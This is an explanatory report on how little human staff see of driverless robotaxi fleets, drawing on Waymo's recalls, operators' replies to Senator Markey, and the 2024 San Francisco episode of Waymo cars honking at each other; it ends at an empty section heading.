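# Unreviewed decisions by driverless vehicle fleets, and whether human oversight can detect when they go wrong

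## How driverless fleets act together and who can observe them

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that one company runs on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The best-known are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around a city, but some companies also run driverless lorries. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and it plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year (Pony AI, 2026, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

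Software makes nearly all the driving decisions in these fleets, such as when to brake, which gap to take, and whether a row of cones closes a lane. No person reviews most of these decisions, and that is all "unsupervised" means here; it does not refer to unsupervised learning, a method for training models. An error by a single car is a fairly familiar traffic problem. In a fleet, however, what one vehicle does can depend on other machines, so a person may have to look at more than one car to tell whether something has gone wrong.

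### One trip and its decisions

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that "driving" covers steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others. Every ADS has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A company might include city streets but exclude freeways or snow. When an ADS cannot continue its trip, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The ADS can often start driving again from there, but sometimes it needs a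 person (Hans and Walter, 2025, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*).

That person is usually far away. In remote assistance, someone gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, someone steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a data link. Shi and colleagues also discuss "remote intervention", in which commands such as an order to make a safe stop override the automated driving system without anyone steering remotely.

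The companies described their remote assistance in early 2026, after Senator Markey's office sent seven American operators 14 questions about it. Aurora's specialists can advise its driverless lorries but cannot drive them remotely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla's staff may change a vehicle's path or waypoints and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 mph, according to the company's letter. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a high-speed road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training. Whether this counts as advice or driving is a matter of definition, and I would not put much weight on the label.

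 What matters for oversight is what the person can make the car do.

A hypothetical robotaxi ride, with details from Waymo's letter to Markey, shows who or what makes each decision. A passenger orders a car by phone and chooses the destination. A dispatch program on the company's servers picks the car. The ADS does all the driving, and for most of the trip no employee watches. Halfway there, a delivery van blocks the lane. The ADS may find its own way around the van, or it may request advice, and software then assigns the request to a free agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty for some 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The agent looks at the scene and suggests a path, which the ADS can take, delay or reject. The agent is then free to take a request from another car. If the connection fails, the ADS looks for a safe place to pull over. After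 the ride, an agent may check that the cabin is clean and empty.

People decide a lot, but mostly in advance or when the automated driving system (ADS) sends them a question. Engineers chose the operational design domain and released the software weeks or months before the trip. The passenger chose the destination, and the agent answered one question from the ADS.

Requests for help are also a poor indicator of whether something is wrong. SAE defines remote assistance as help with a situation that the automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage. But Waymo's vehicles send requests in ambiguous situations even when the ADS could confidently proceed, and the ADS resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent replies. Staff therefore handle many requests from cars that don't need help, and they may receive none from a car that is confidently making a mistake.

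### How one vehicle comes to depend on others

The van in that example was not part of the car's fleet, but often the other vehicle is. It can affect what the car does in four ways: through central dispatch and shared maps, direct radio messages, reactions on the road, and common software.

Dispatch is the simplest way for a fleet to act together. One program can send two robotaxis to the same narrow street even if neither has any information about the other. The letters to Markey contain one clear example of central control. Zoox, another robotaxi operator, says it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they have too much to do. A passenger may wait longer for a car because cars elsewhere have been sending requests to those staff. Waymo exercised another kind of central control in November 2026, when it changed its vehicles' operating scope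 to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported. According to the same article, driverless cars of this type rely on detailed maps that companies prepare in advance. If a fleet shares a map, any error in it is in every car's copy, and roadworks can put all the copies out of date overnight.

Vehicles can also exchange radio messages with each other, roadside equipment, networks and other road users. Engineers call this V2X, for "vehicle to everything". A car that brakes for ice could warn the cars behind it, which would then depend on the warning being true. The operators' letters describe encrypted links between a vehicle and the company's own staff. Markey asked about remote assistance, so the replies do not show whether any of these fleets also uses messages between vehicles.

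Cars also affect each other without exchanging messages. An ADS has to respond to whatever is around it, including other cars running the same ADS, so we can infer that a fleet has this form of dependence without its operator confirming it. Suppose one robotaxi stops and the one behind it reverses to make room. The first car detects the movement and adjusts, and the second responds to that adjustment. This can create a loop even when each car behaves exactly as its engineers intended.

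The best documentary evidence concerns shared software, which lets one company repair thousands of cars with an update but also lets it spread a fault to them. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet because a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane and fail to stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that the company knew which cars had the fault because it owns all of them and has a record of the software on each. Every affected car had already received an interim remedy. Waymo had also updated every affected vehicle before it filed a recall over school buses in December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

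Waymo issued another recall a month after the flooding recall. It covered up to 3,871 units of the company's fifth-generation ADS, whose software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported the dates of the incidents from Waymo's report to the regulator. In the Phoenix area, robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of lane closures.

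The recall report attributes the mistake that seven cars made on one day to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or lost service affects many vehicles at once because they share it. The cars ran the same program in similar conditions, so they behaved similarly. Other forms of dependence may have contributed. A routing program could have sent several cars to the same closure, and one car could have followed another through the cones. Nothing in the published account requires the cars to have exchanged information, although seven cars making the same mistake on one day can look like coordination.

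To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need different records for each. The company's servers record dispatch instructions, and the sender's and receiver's logs record radio messages. For a shared fault, the investigator needs the software version on each car and, ideally, a replay of the same scene with only one car. Cars reacting to each other on the road is probably the hardest explanation to establish, because each car's log can look reasonable by itself. The investigator has to align two or more logs on a common clock to see the loop of reactions.

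### Who could notice

A departure is behaviour by a vehicle or fleet that violates the law, the design intent or the operator's stated limits. Driving into a coned-off lane is a clear example. The possible observers are the onboard software, remote staff, engineers who read logs, passengers, bystanders, police, city agencies and regulators.

Onboard software is the fastest of these. Waymo's ADS pulls over when it detects a collision, whether or not a person confirms the collision. A company can also add a runtime monitor, software that checks a system's behaviour against rules or expectations while the system operates. But a check works only on what the system has registered. When a Waymo car failed to recognise a construction zone, a rule against entering construction zones would not have been triggered unless the monitor could detect the cones independently.

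Remote staff mostly see what vehicles send them. Waymo's agents do not watch cars to spot trouble. Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Zoox wrote that its remote team monitors the fleet, but also that team members are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends a request, so it is unclear how much they would see of a car that had not sent one. German law accepts a similar arrangement. Hans and Walter note that it makes a "technical supervisor" responsible for compliance with traffic law without requiring that person to watch the driving continuously.

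Engineers review events later and have more data to examine. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle and audits the logs regularly, Tesla audits selected sessions each week, and Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool. These records cover only help sessions, so they omit any car that never requests help. The vehicles' own sensor logs could fill the gap, but Waymo's response team collects them after crashes and safety incidents, so somebody must first know there was an incident. According to Tesla's letter, its stored vehicle data can be accessed only after a safety-critical event, with the user's consent or when the law requires it. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means that evidence of an unnoticed departure from expected behavior may remain in storage without anyone having grounds to look at it.

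Passengers, by contrast, can watch the road from inside the car but know little about what the car is supposed to do. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one of the Bay Area cars, could tell at once that something was wrong. He told reporters that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times. Tesla riders can also ask for help, which opens an audio link to remote staff. Bystanders see the car from outside and have even less information.

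Police officers and road crews know about changes to a street that maps don't show, such as a lane that closed an hour ago. They are also at risk. Infobae reported that transport unions and associations of road workers have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who ordinarily rely on eye contact with a driver. Officers can't always control these cars, either. One of Waymo's two November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

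Regulators usually learn of a departure late, from the operator or the press. They can compel companies to disclose information, but the replies to Markey show the limits of what regulators and the public can see otherwise. Waymo declined to disclose how often its cars request help, how many vehicles it has per agent, or its incident-level logs, saying these are trade secrets. Tesla withheld answers on similar grounds. May Mobility, a smaller operator, argued that its request rate changes too quickly, and that companies measure it too differently, for the number to mean much. That argument has some merit, but without any figures an outsider cannot tell whether a fall in requests comes from better driving or from cars failing to request help when they should.

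### From departure to detection

Having an observer nearby is therefore not enough. For oversight to work on a particular departure, four things have to happen in order:

1. The departure leaves a trace, such as a log entry, a video or a passenger's memory.
2. The trace reaches a person or program that could do something about it.
3. That person or program recognises it as a departure.
4. There is still time to act.

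The test fails if any step fails, and each step needs a different remedy. More recording helps only with leaving a trace. If nobody opens the log, the trace reaches no one, and a better sensor would not change that. Even a trained person looking straight at the scene can fail to recognize a problem. If that person misjudges the scene and the ADS accepts their advice, the car goes wrong despite human help. Every company told Senator Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that claim.

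Whether people detect a departure depends largely on whether the vehicle raises an alert. In a flagged departure, the vehicle reports a fault or asks for help, and the alert goes directly to someone whose job is to respond. In an unflagged departure, the vehicle keeps moving and the remote agent receives no alert, so detection depends on a passenger's complaint, a police report or an engineer with a reason to search. Unflagged departures are harder for oversight to detect because the same judgement that caused the error often determines whether the vehicle raises an alert.

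Detection must also be fast, and how fast depends on what it is meant to prevent. Detection within seconds can change the event itself, but even that is demanding for a car on a freeway. Waymo says its ADS receives advice, on average, "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, and a car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance can help only after the ADS has stopped the vehicle. Their claim is probably too strong as a general rule, since Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and Waymo describes requests that its ADS sends while still driving. It seems about right for a car already among the cones at speed.

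An operator that detects an error within hours is too late to help the first car but can still protect the others. If it learns in the morning that one car entered a closed lane, it can keep the rest of the fleet off that road by the afternoon. Shared software can repeat an error across the fleet, but it also lets the operator treat the first error as a warning about every other car with the same version. If detection takes months, only slower measures remain, such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

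Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes show how these timescales combine. Passengers could have noticed within seconds. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, 58 days after the first construction-zone entry in its report and three weeks after the seven Bay Area entries. It is unclear from the published dates when its engineers first recognised the pattern, so the delay may have been in recognising it or in deciding what to do. Infobae counted 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October. Three were on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating scope to keep cars away from closures, and none of those three caused a collision or an injury. By then Waymo knew about the fault, so detection was no longer the obstacle, but its first attempt to act had fallen short. California barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways that month, and Waymo stopped freeway driving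 across the United States while it worked on a remedy, as The Straits Times reported.

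## Waymo's remote assistance: what its staff see and when

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a public guide to remote assistance, describes how a car that reaches an unusual row of cones can send a remote agent a question about which lane they close. But in spring 2026, several Waymo cars drove past cones and signs into closed freeway lanes. Whether a person could have caught these mistakes depends on what has to happen before an agent sees the road.

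### From request to answer

The automated driving system (ADS) starts the exchange by sending a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained in the company's 17 February 2026 letter to Senator Markey that its software passes the request only to an available agent certified for that type of task. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before handling live ones, and they retrain every six months.

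The agent can then watch live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected around the car, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. In principle, the agent could notice a barrier in the video that is missing from the picture. But agents are answering a specific question, and Waymo judges them partly on how long they take, so they have little reason to look for other problems.

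Most questions that agents answer are simple, such as the one about the cones. An agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck and a Waymo car were on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's software does not ordinarily drive across private driveways, so an agent guided the car to make more room for the truck.

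The ADS keeps control while it waits for an agent's answer, and it checks any answer against the car's current surroundings. Waymo's letter describes a car that received a suggested path but held back because a cyclist was about to enter that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, then merged after the agent proposed merging. If the ADS finds no safe way forward, it stops the car, and Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it.

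It is unclear whether Waymo's agents ever watch video from a car when no request is open. Waymo stated in its letter that they do not do this routinely, but it did not state whether its tools allow it. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can connect to a car only when software assigns them to it.

### The Event Response Team

Waymo reserves its most complex work for the Event Response Team, senior agents who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, deal with police and passengers, arrange towing and collect data for reports to regulators. Only they may use Waymo's tool for slowly moving a stopped car off a fast road. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds.

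Every duty that Waymo lists for this team begins after a person or a system has detected an event. A crash sets off an alert, and a police officer at the scene can call the company. A car that drives smoothly down a closed lane doesn't set off a collision alert, so the team would probably have to wait for someone to report it.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty, including the Event Response Team, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The vehicles drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week, so each agent-hour corresponds to about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides.

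The figure of 43 overstates the number of moving cars per agent, because a fleet includes cars that are charging, waiting for a mechanic or parked when demand is low. Waymo gave no figure for cars on the road at one time, but the number can be roughly estimated from its mileage. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour across the fleet. If a car in service averages 15 mph including stops (an assumption, not Waymo's figure), then about 1,590 cars are driving at an average moment, or 23 per agent. Assuming 20 mph gives 17 per agent, and 10 mph gives 34. The number must be higher at rush hour than before dawn.

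Seventy people may well be enough to answer requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles that the fleet drives. Waymo withholds the real request rate, so outsiders cannot tell how close its staff come to that limit. An average would also not show surges, such as the backlog of requests in San Francisco in December 2025.

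Seventy people are far too few to watch the cars. Even if they stopped answering requests and spent their whole shifts checking each moving car for 30 seconds at a time, an agent with 23 cars would return to the same one only every 690 seconds, or 11.5 minutes. A check would overlap with a 20-second departure about 7% of the time, since (20 + 30) / 690 is roughly 0.07. The agent would still have to recognise the departure from the part they saw.

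Waymo's actual arrangement gives agents even less chance of catching an unflagged departure as it happens. The car sends no request, so no task enters the agents' queue and no agent has a reason to open the car's video. Even if the car's sensors record everything and several agents are idle, none of them is shown the recording during the event. Faster connections and better training would not help, because both matter only after the car sends a request.

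Agents may catch a few errors by chance. Waymo's cars send some requests about situations that the ADS could handle alone, so an agent might be looking at a car when something unrelated goes wrong. But requests come from scenes that the ADS treats as ambiguous, so they are not a random sample of the fleet's driving. An ADS that has failed to detect a construction zone may not treat the scene as ambiguous.

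The share of driving that people see is also likely to shrink. Waymo told Markey that improvements to its automated driving system had materially reduced requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. Fewer requests are good for the service and may well reflect better driving, but there will also be more miles per agent that nobody has looked at.

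### What seven companies would disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares Waymo's arrangements with those of six other companies. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and his staff sent follow-up questions. The findings rest mostly on what the companies chose to disclose, so they are good evidence of stated policies but weaker evidence of what happens on an ordinary shift.

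All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day but withholds the numbers. Motional disclosed what share of its remote interactions involved each type of problem, but not how many interactions there were. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. That suggests its automated driving system got better at driving around obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

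Markey's office argues that the public needs the intervention rate to judge how autonomous these cars are. But Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) advise against using the number of requests as a measure of performance in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a report for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. In their example, a vehicle blocks a two-lane road, and a driverless car has to cross a double yellow line to pass it. One operator makes the car wait for a person's permission, while another has tested the manoeuvre extensively and lets the ADS proceed alone. Both cars get past safely, but the first operator records far more requests, even though its system may be the safer one.

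A count of remote assistance requests, together with the length of each session, would show how much of a fleet's driving any person sees. A sudden drop in requests after a software update would also give engineers a reason to examine the logs from cars that had stopped sending them. However, the count would be a bad way to rank companies, and a regulator that penalised high counts could push operators to remove useful checks.

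The companies were more forthcoming about latency, the time data takes to travel between a car and an agent. The table gives the one-way figures Markey's office obtained.

| Company | One-way latency |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo | Median of about 150 ms for American centres and 250 ms for centres abroad |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms in general, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car |
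| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No average or worst-case figure |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office considers their longer delay a safety risk. Waymo replied that the network route matters more than physical distance, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. By Waymo's own figures, the delay is still longer overseas, at 250 milliseconds compared with 150 in the US. At 65 mph, a car travels about 7 metres during the longer delay and 4 metres during the shorter one.

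How much a delay matters depends on what the agent is doing. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a similar limit for remote assistance. A typical round trip to the Philippines takes about half a second and the whole exchange averages "a matter of seconds", so most of the wait is probably the time an agent needs to understand the scene and respond.

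The overseas staff have drawn other objections too. Waymo requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, although it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate. Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to state that its staff may drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla wrote that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Markey's office finds it especially worrying that Tesla did not say how often staff intervene, because they can drive the cars. Direct driving is of little use for correcting an unflagged departure, though, since staff cannot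 take over a car travelling at normal speed.

The companies all rely on the automated driving system (ADS) to reject bad advice, since it remains responsible for the driving. Motional wrote that its cars will not follow a path if the ADS detects an object in it. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with actual conditions, even if the agent had been looking at old images.

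This is a reasonable defence against physical hazards, because the car's sensor data is newer than the agent's information. It is weaker when the ADS has sent a question about something it could not determine. If an agent wrongly answers that a lane is open, the ADS may have no independent grounds for rejecting the answer. In Austin, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

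TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, visiting one facility for several days. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's best-practice guide and examined whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate for agents' answers, which would be the most useful figure here.

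### How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator could employ people to watch cars that have not sent requests. Rudin and colleagues, a MITRE team, compare two ways of organising remote staff, using data from two operations centres, specialists' experience at other companies and practice in fields such as aviation. Companies in the industry contributed time and expertise to the work. Under assignment-based allocation, each person monitors a fixed set of cars. Under queue-based allocation, which Waymo uses, the next free person takes the next request. Queues let fewer people support a larger fleet but provide "less active vehicle oversight", as the team acknowledges.

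Rudin and colleagues also distinguish between help that a car prompts and help that staff initiate. A car may propose options for a person to approve, or it may need the person to supply an answer or a path. Staff can also act without a prompt, for example by ordering a car to reach a minimal risk condition or by marking an area for the fleet to avoid. Only staff-initiated help could interrupt a departure that the car has not flagged, and the researchers note that it may need a separate team to watch for when to step in.

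One of their suggestions is that staff periodically check that each car is working as expected, much as pilots check an autopilot. At Waymo's staffing levels, the 7% estimate above suggests that such checks would miss most brief departures. They would be more likely to catch a fault that persists for a whole trip, such as a car repeatedly stopping too far from the kerb.

Software could direct staff to a car that needs attention, but it has limited data during a trip. An automated car can generate terabytes of data in several hours, and operators usually transfer the full logs by cable at the depot. During the trip, mobile networks carry only a selection, such as location, speed and direction. On a map of those three values, a car in a closed freeway lane could look like any other car.

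If someone has already marked the closure as an avoidance area, software can compare the car's position with that area, even if the ADS has not recognised any cones. Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of a centre's performance, including violations of avoidance areas, the time it takes to send a new area to the fleet, and the number of times staff order a car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The last may be the most informative for oversight, because it would include cases in which a person noticed unsafe behaviour and intervened.

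Research gives no universal limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, and much of it comes from other fields. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports several studies of drone operators. In the first, the researchers concluded that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones with suitable automation and status indicators. That study covered only health monitoring, which is one part of a drone mission, so the researchers ran a second study on controlling missions and payloads. Its participants were ten men who had worked with military drones or sensors for 3 to 10 years.

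At a ratio of 15 cars to one person, watching the estimated 1,590 moving Waymo cars would require about 106 people at all times, in addition to those answering requests. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would need about 700 if the same share of it were on the road. Those numbers are large but not absurd. The greater problem is that a drone's status indicators report technical faults, and a car in the wrong lane may have none. Judging whether a car is driving appropriately for its surroundings is a different and probably harder task, so 15 cars per person seems too many.

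Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) designed and tested a workstation closer to Waymo's system in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. Participants resolved driving scenarios while doing a second task that added to their mental load. They still understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly. According to the MITRE team's account of the same research, the extra load slowed them down and reduced their awareness of the situation, even in routine tasks. Both findings can be true, since performance can fall and remain adequate. But the participants were dealing with situations already brought to their attention, so the study is better evidence that staff can handle a queue of requests than that they can spot problems by watching.

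Another difficulty is that an operator assigned 15 cars could leave 14 unwatched while handling one at a difficult junction. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at roadworks and measures how one operator copes with requests from several vehicles at once. It takes up a question from earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues. If one of an operator's N vehicles needs their full attention, how many extra operators do the rest need? The answer could be as high as N − 1.

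Even a person who is watching needs time to react. Rudin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers took over from automation after an alert. The drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in 2.72 seconds. These drivers were sitting in the car and received a warning. A remote supervisor would probably be slower, because they would have to notice without a warning that the vehicle had gone wrong.

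More screens might not help. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review of research on remote staff, warns that extra information can overload them and that a shift with very few problems may make them less vigilant. This is a fair argument for Waymo's system, because people are likely to do badly at watching hours of uneventful video from cars that rarely make mistakes, whereas answering a specific question keeps them engaged.

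A test could still measure what the staff miss. Rudin and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator lets a commercial drone company propose its own ratio of aircraft to pilots, then requires the company to demonstrate that the ratio works across its full range of operating conditions. A similar test for driverless fleets could simulate departures in which the car sends no request, and record how many the staff notice and how soon. Staff at a centre that relies on requests alone would probably notice almost none of these departures while they were happening.

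## Waymo vehicles sounding their horns at each other in a San Francisco parking lot, 2024

In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot sounded their horns at each other, waking people in the neighbourhood for more than two weeks. Each car was probably doing what its engineers had designed it to do, whereas the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes were each visibly in the wrong place.

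### What happened on Second Street

The lot is near Second and Harrison Streets, next to several tall apartment buildings. Waymo's cars began waiting and charging there between rides in late July, and the honking started on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up* reported that residents' videos showed cars filing into the lot and trying to reverse into spaces, which appeared to set off the horns of other Waymo cars. The noise was worst at about 4 a.m. and in the evening rush hour. Christopher Cherry, who lived next door, said it began with "a couple of honks here and there" and got worse as more cars arrived. On 8 August he noted more than a dozen bursts of honking that interrupted his work at home.

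Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived above the lot, pointed two cameras at it and began a 24-hour livestream on 5 August. This created a continuous public record outside Waymo's control, which later let reporters check whether the company's fixes had worked. Other residents complained through Waymo's support page. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes another neighbour, Randol White, who had received no reply when he spoke to reporters and compared the experience to "yelling into the void".

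In its first public statement, on Saturday 10 August, Waymo acknowledged that its cars "may briefly honk while navigating our parking lots" and said it had identified the cause. White objected to the word "briefly".

On Tuesday 13 August, Waymo announced that it had updated the software. That night several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, got stuck behind one another and honked there, according to The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. Waymo stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac and installed a second fix on Wednesday, as Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reported. The lot was then quiet for a couple of days.

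The honking returned that weekend, when enough cars came back at once to queue on the road outside. The Verge dates this to early Sunday, while Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports honking at 4 a.m. on Saturday, so there may have been two episodes. On Monday 19 August, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined Tung's livestream to apologise and take questions. He said all the cars now had the updated software.

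The problem lasted 17 days if counted from 28 July to the second fix, which matches the two and a half weeks in The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024), or about three weeks if the weekend relapse is included. Waymo's first update came only three days after its first public statement, so most of the delay came before that statement. Waymo has not said when it first read the complaints, so it is unclear how much of that time it was unaware of the problem. Tung and other residents told NBC Bay Area that the company responded only after they had started livestreaming and talking to the press.

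### How a sensible rule produced the noise

A Waymo car honks when another vehicle reverses towards it, as heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* explains. Waymo introduced the feature in January 2024 to prevent low-speed collisions. Nihalani told residents that the company wanted fewer collisions even when its own car would not be at fault, according to Pena's *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (2024).

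Suppose a Waymo car is waiting behind a van, and the van's driver starts to reverse without looking. The car's ADS detects the van and sounds the horn. The driver hears it and brakes. The van is no longer getting closer, so the ADS does not honk again. The horn works because it alerts a human driver who hadn't noticed the car.

In the lot, the same rule probably worked like this:

1. Car A returns from a trip and reverses into a space between cars B and C, which are already there.
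2. B and C each detect a vehicle reversing at close range, and each sounds its horn.
3. There is no distracted driver in A to warn. A's own sensors cover every direction, so its ADS has probably detected B and C already.
4. A still has to park. It keeps reversing, or pulls out and tries again, and B and C may honk again.
5. Once A has parked, it can honk at the next car that arrives.

The fourth step is an inference, since no published account establishes how a Waymo car responds to a horn. The fifth would explain Cherry's observation that the noise grew as the lot filled up, since each arriving car set off some horns and added one more.

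Waymo said each car did not recognise the vehicle next to it as another Waymo, so it honked as it would at a human driver.

In the queue on the road, one car reversed towards the car behind, which honked and reversed too. That brought it closer to the next car, which did the same, and so on down the line. The Verge called this a chain reaction. In the lot, one car's movement made another honk, but nothing suggests that it made the other car move.

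A simple calculation shows why this is rare on an ordinary street. Let *p* be the share of vehicles in a long queue that run the same software, and *q* the probability that such a car reverses when the one ahead reverses towards it. Assume that human drivers honk but stay where they are. Each reversing car makes *pq* more cars reverse on average, so the expected total, including the first car, is 1 + *pq* + (*pq*)² + …, or 1 / (1 − *pq*). Suppose *q* is 0.9. The expected total is 10 cars if all the vehicles are robotaxis, but about 1.02 if only 2% are, so on an ordinary street the chain almost never gets past the first car.

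The cars run the same software in the lot as on public roads, and only the surrounding traffic differs. This may be why six months on public roads did not expose the problem before Waymo opened the lot. A test of one car among human drivers could have missed it, however many miles the car drove. If Waymo's fleet grows as planned, robotaxis will make up a larger share of traffic on ordinary streets, and similar effects could appear there.

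Each car that honked in the lot seems to have followed the rule, because another vehicle was reversing nearby. But Nihalani said that Waymo never intended its cars to honk at each other in parking lots, so the fleet as a whole did not behave as designed. The cars that missed the lot and entered the cul-de-sac are a less clear example, since a routing error could explain their behavior. Waymo has not published the logs that would show the cause.

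### What an alarm would have needed to count

An alarm that monitored each car separately would probably not have gone off. No collision was reported that would have triggered a crash alert, and the horns were working properly. A car that honks while another one parks doesn't need a remote agent's help. The cars stuck in the cul-de-sac may well have requested help, but an agent answering one of those requests would have seen a blocked car rather than a noise problem.

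A limit on each car's honking could also have missed the noise. Suppose 40 cars in the lot each honk three times in an hour. None would exceed a limit of ten an hour, but the neighbours would hear 120 honks, or one every 30 seconds on average.

A better measure is horn uses per vehicle-hour (one vehicle operating for one hour), sorted by location and time of day. If Waymo's cars normally honked 0.2 times per vehicle-hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, then a rate of three in one lot would be 15 times the normal rate. Without the sorting, the increase would be easy to miss. Suppose those 40 cars belong to a fleet of 300 that operates all day, and the honking lasts two hours each night. The fleet would ordinarily honk 1,440 times a day, and the lot would add 224, raising the citywide daily total by only about 16%. An engineer could easily attribute that to heavier traffic.

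Waymo could also count how often one of its cars honks at another. The cars did not recognise each other at the time, but the company has their locations and could match them afterwards. The count should be close to zero on public streets, but in the lot it would have included nearly all of the honks, which would point to the cause as well as the place. Someone at the company would still have to receive an alarm based on this fleet-level count and decide that honking beside apartments at 4 a.m. mattered.

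The fix seems to have been specific to the location. NBC Bay Area described software fixes that stopped the honking "in and around this lot", and the relapse began on the road outside. A fix of that kind leaves the rule unchanged wherever else Waymo's cars gather. Nihalani said the company would love to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles, which would be more general. But even with that feature, the cars in the queue might still have reversed one after another, and without the honking the neighbours would have had much less reason to look.

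### Streets that kept filling with cars

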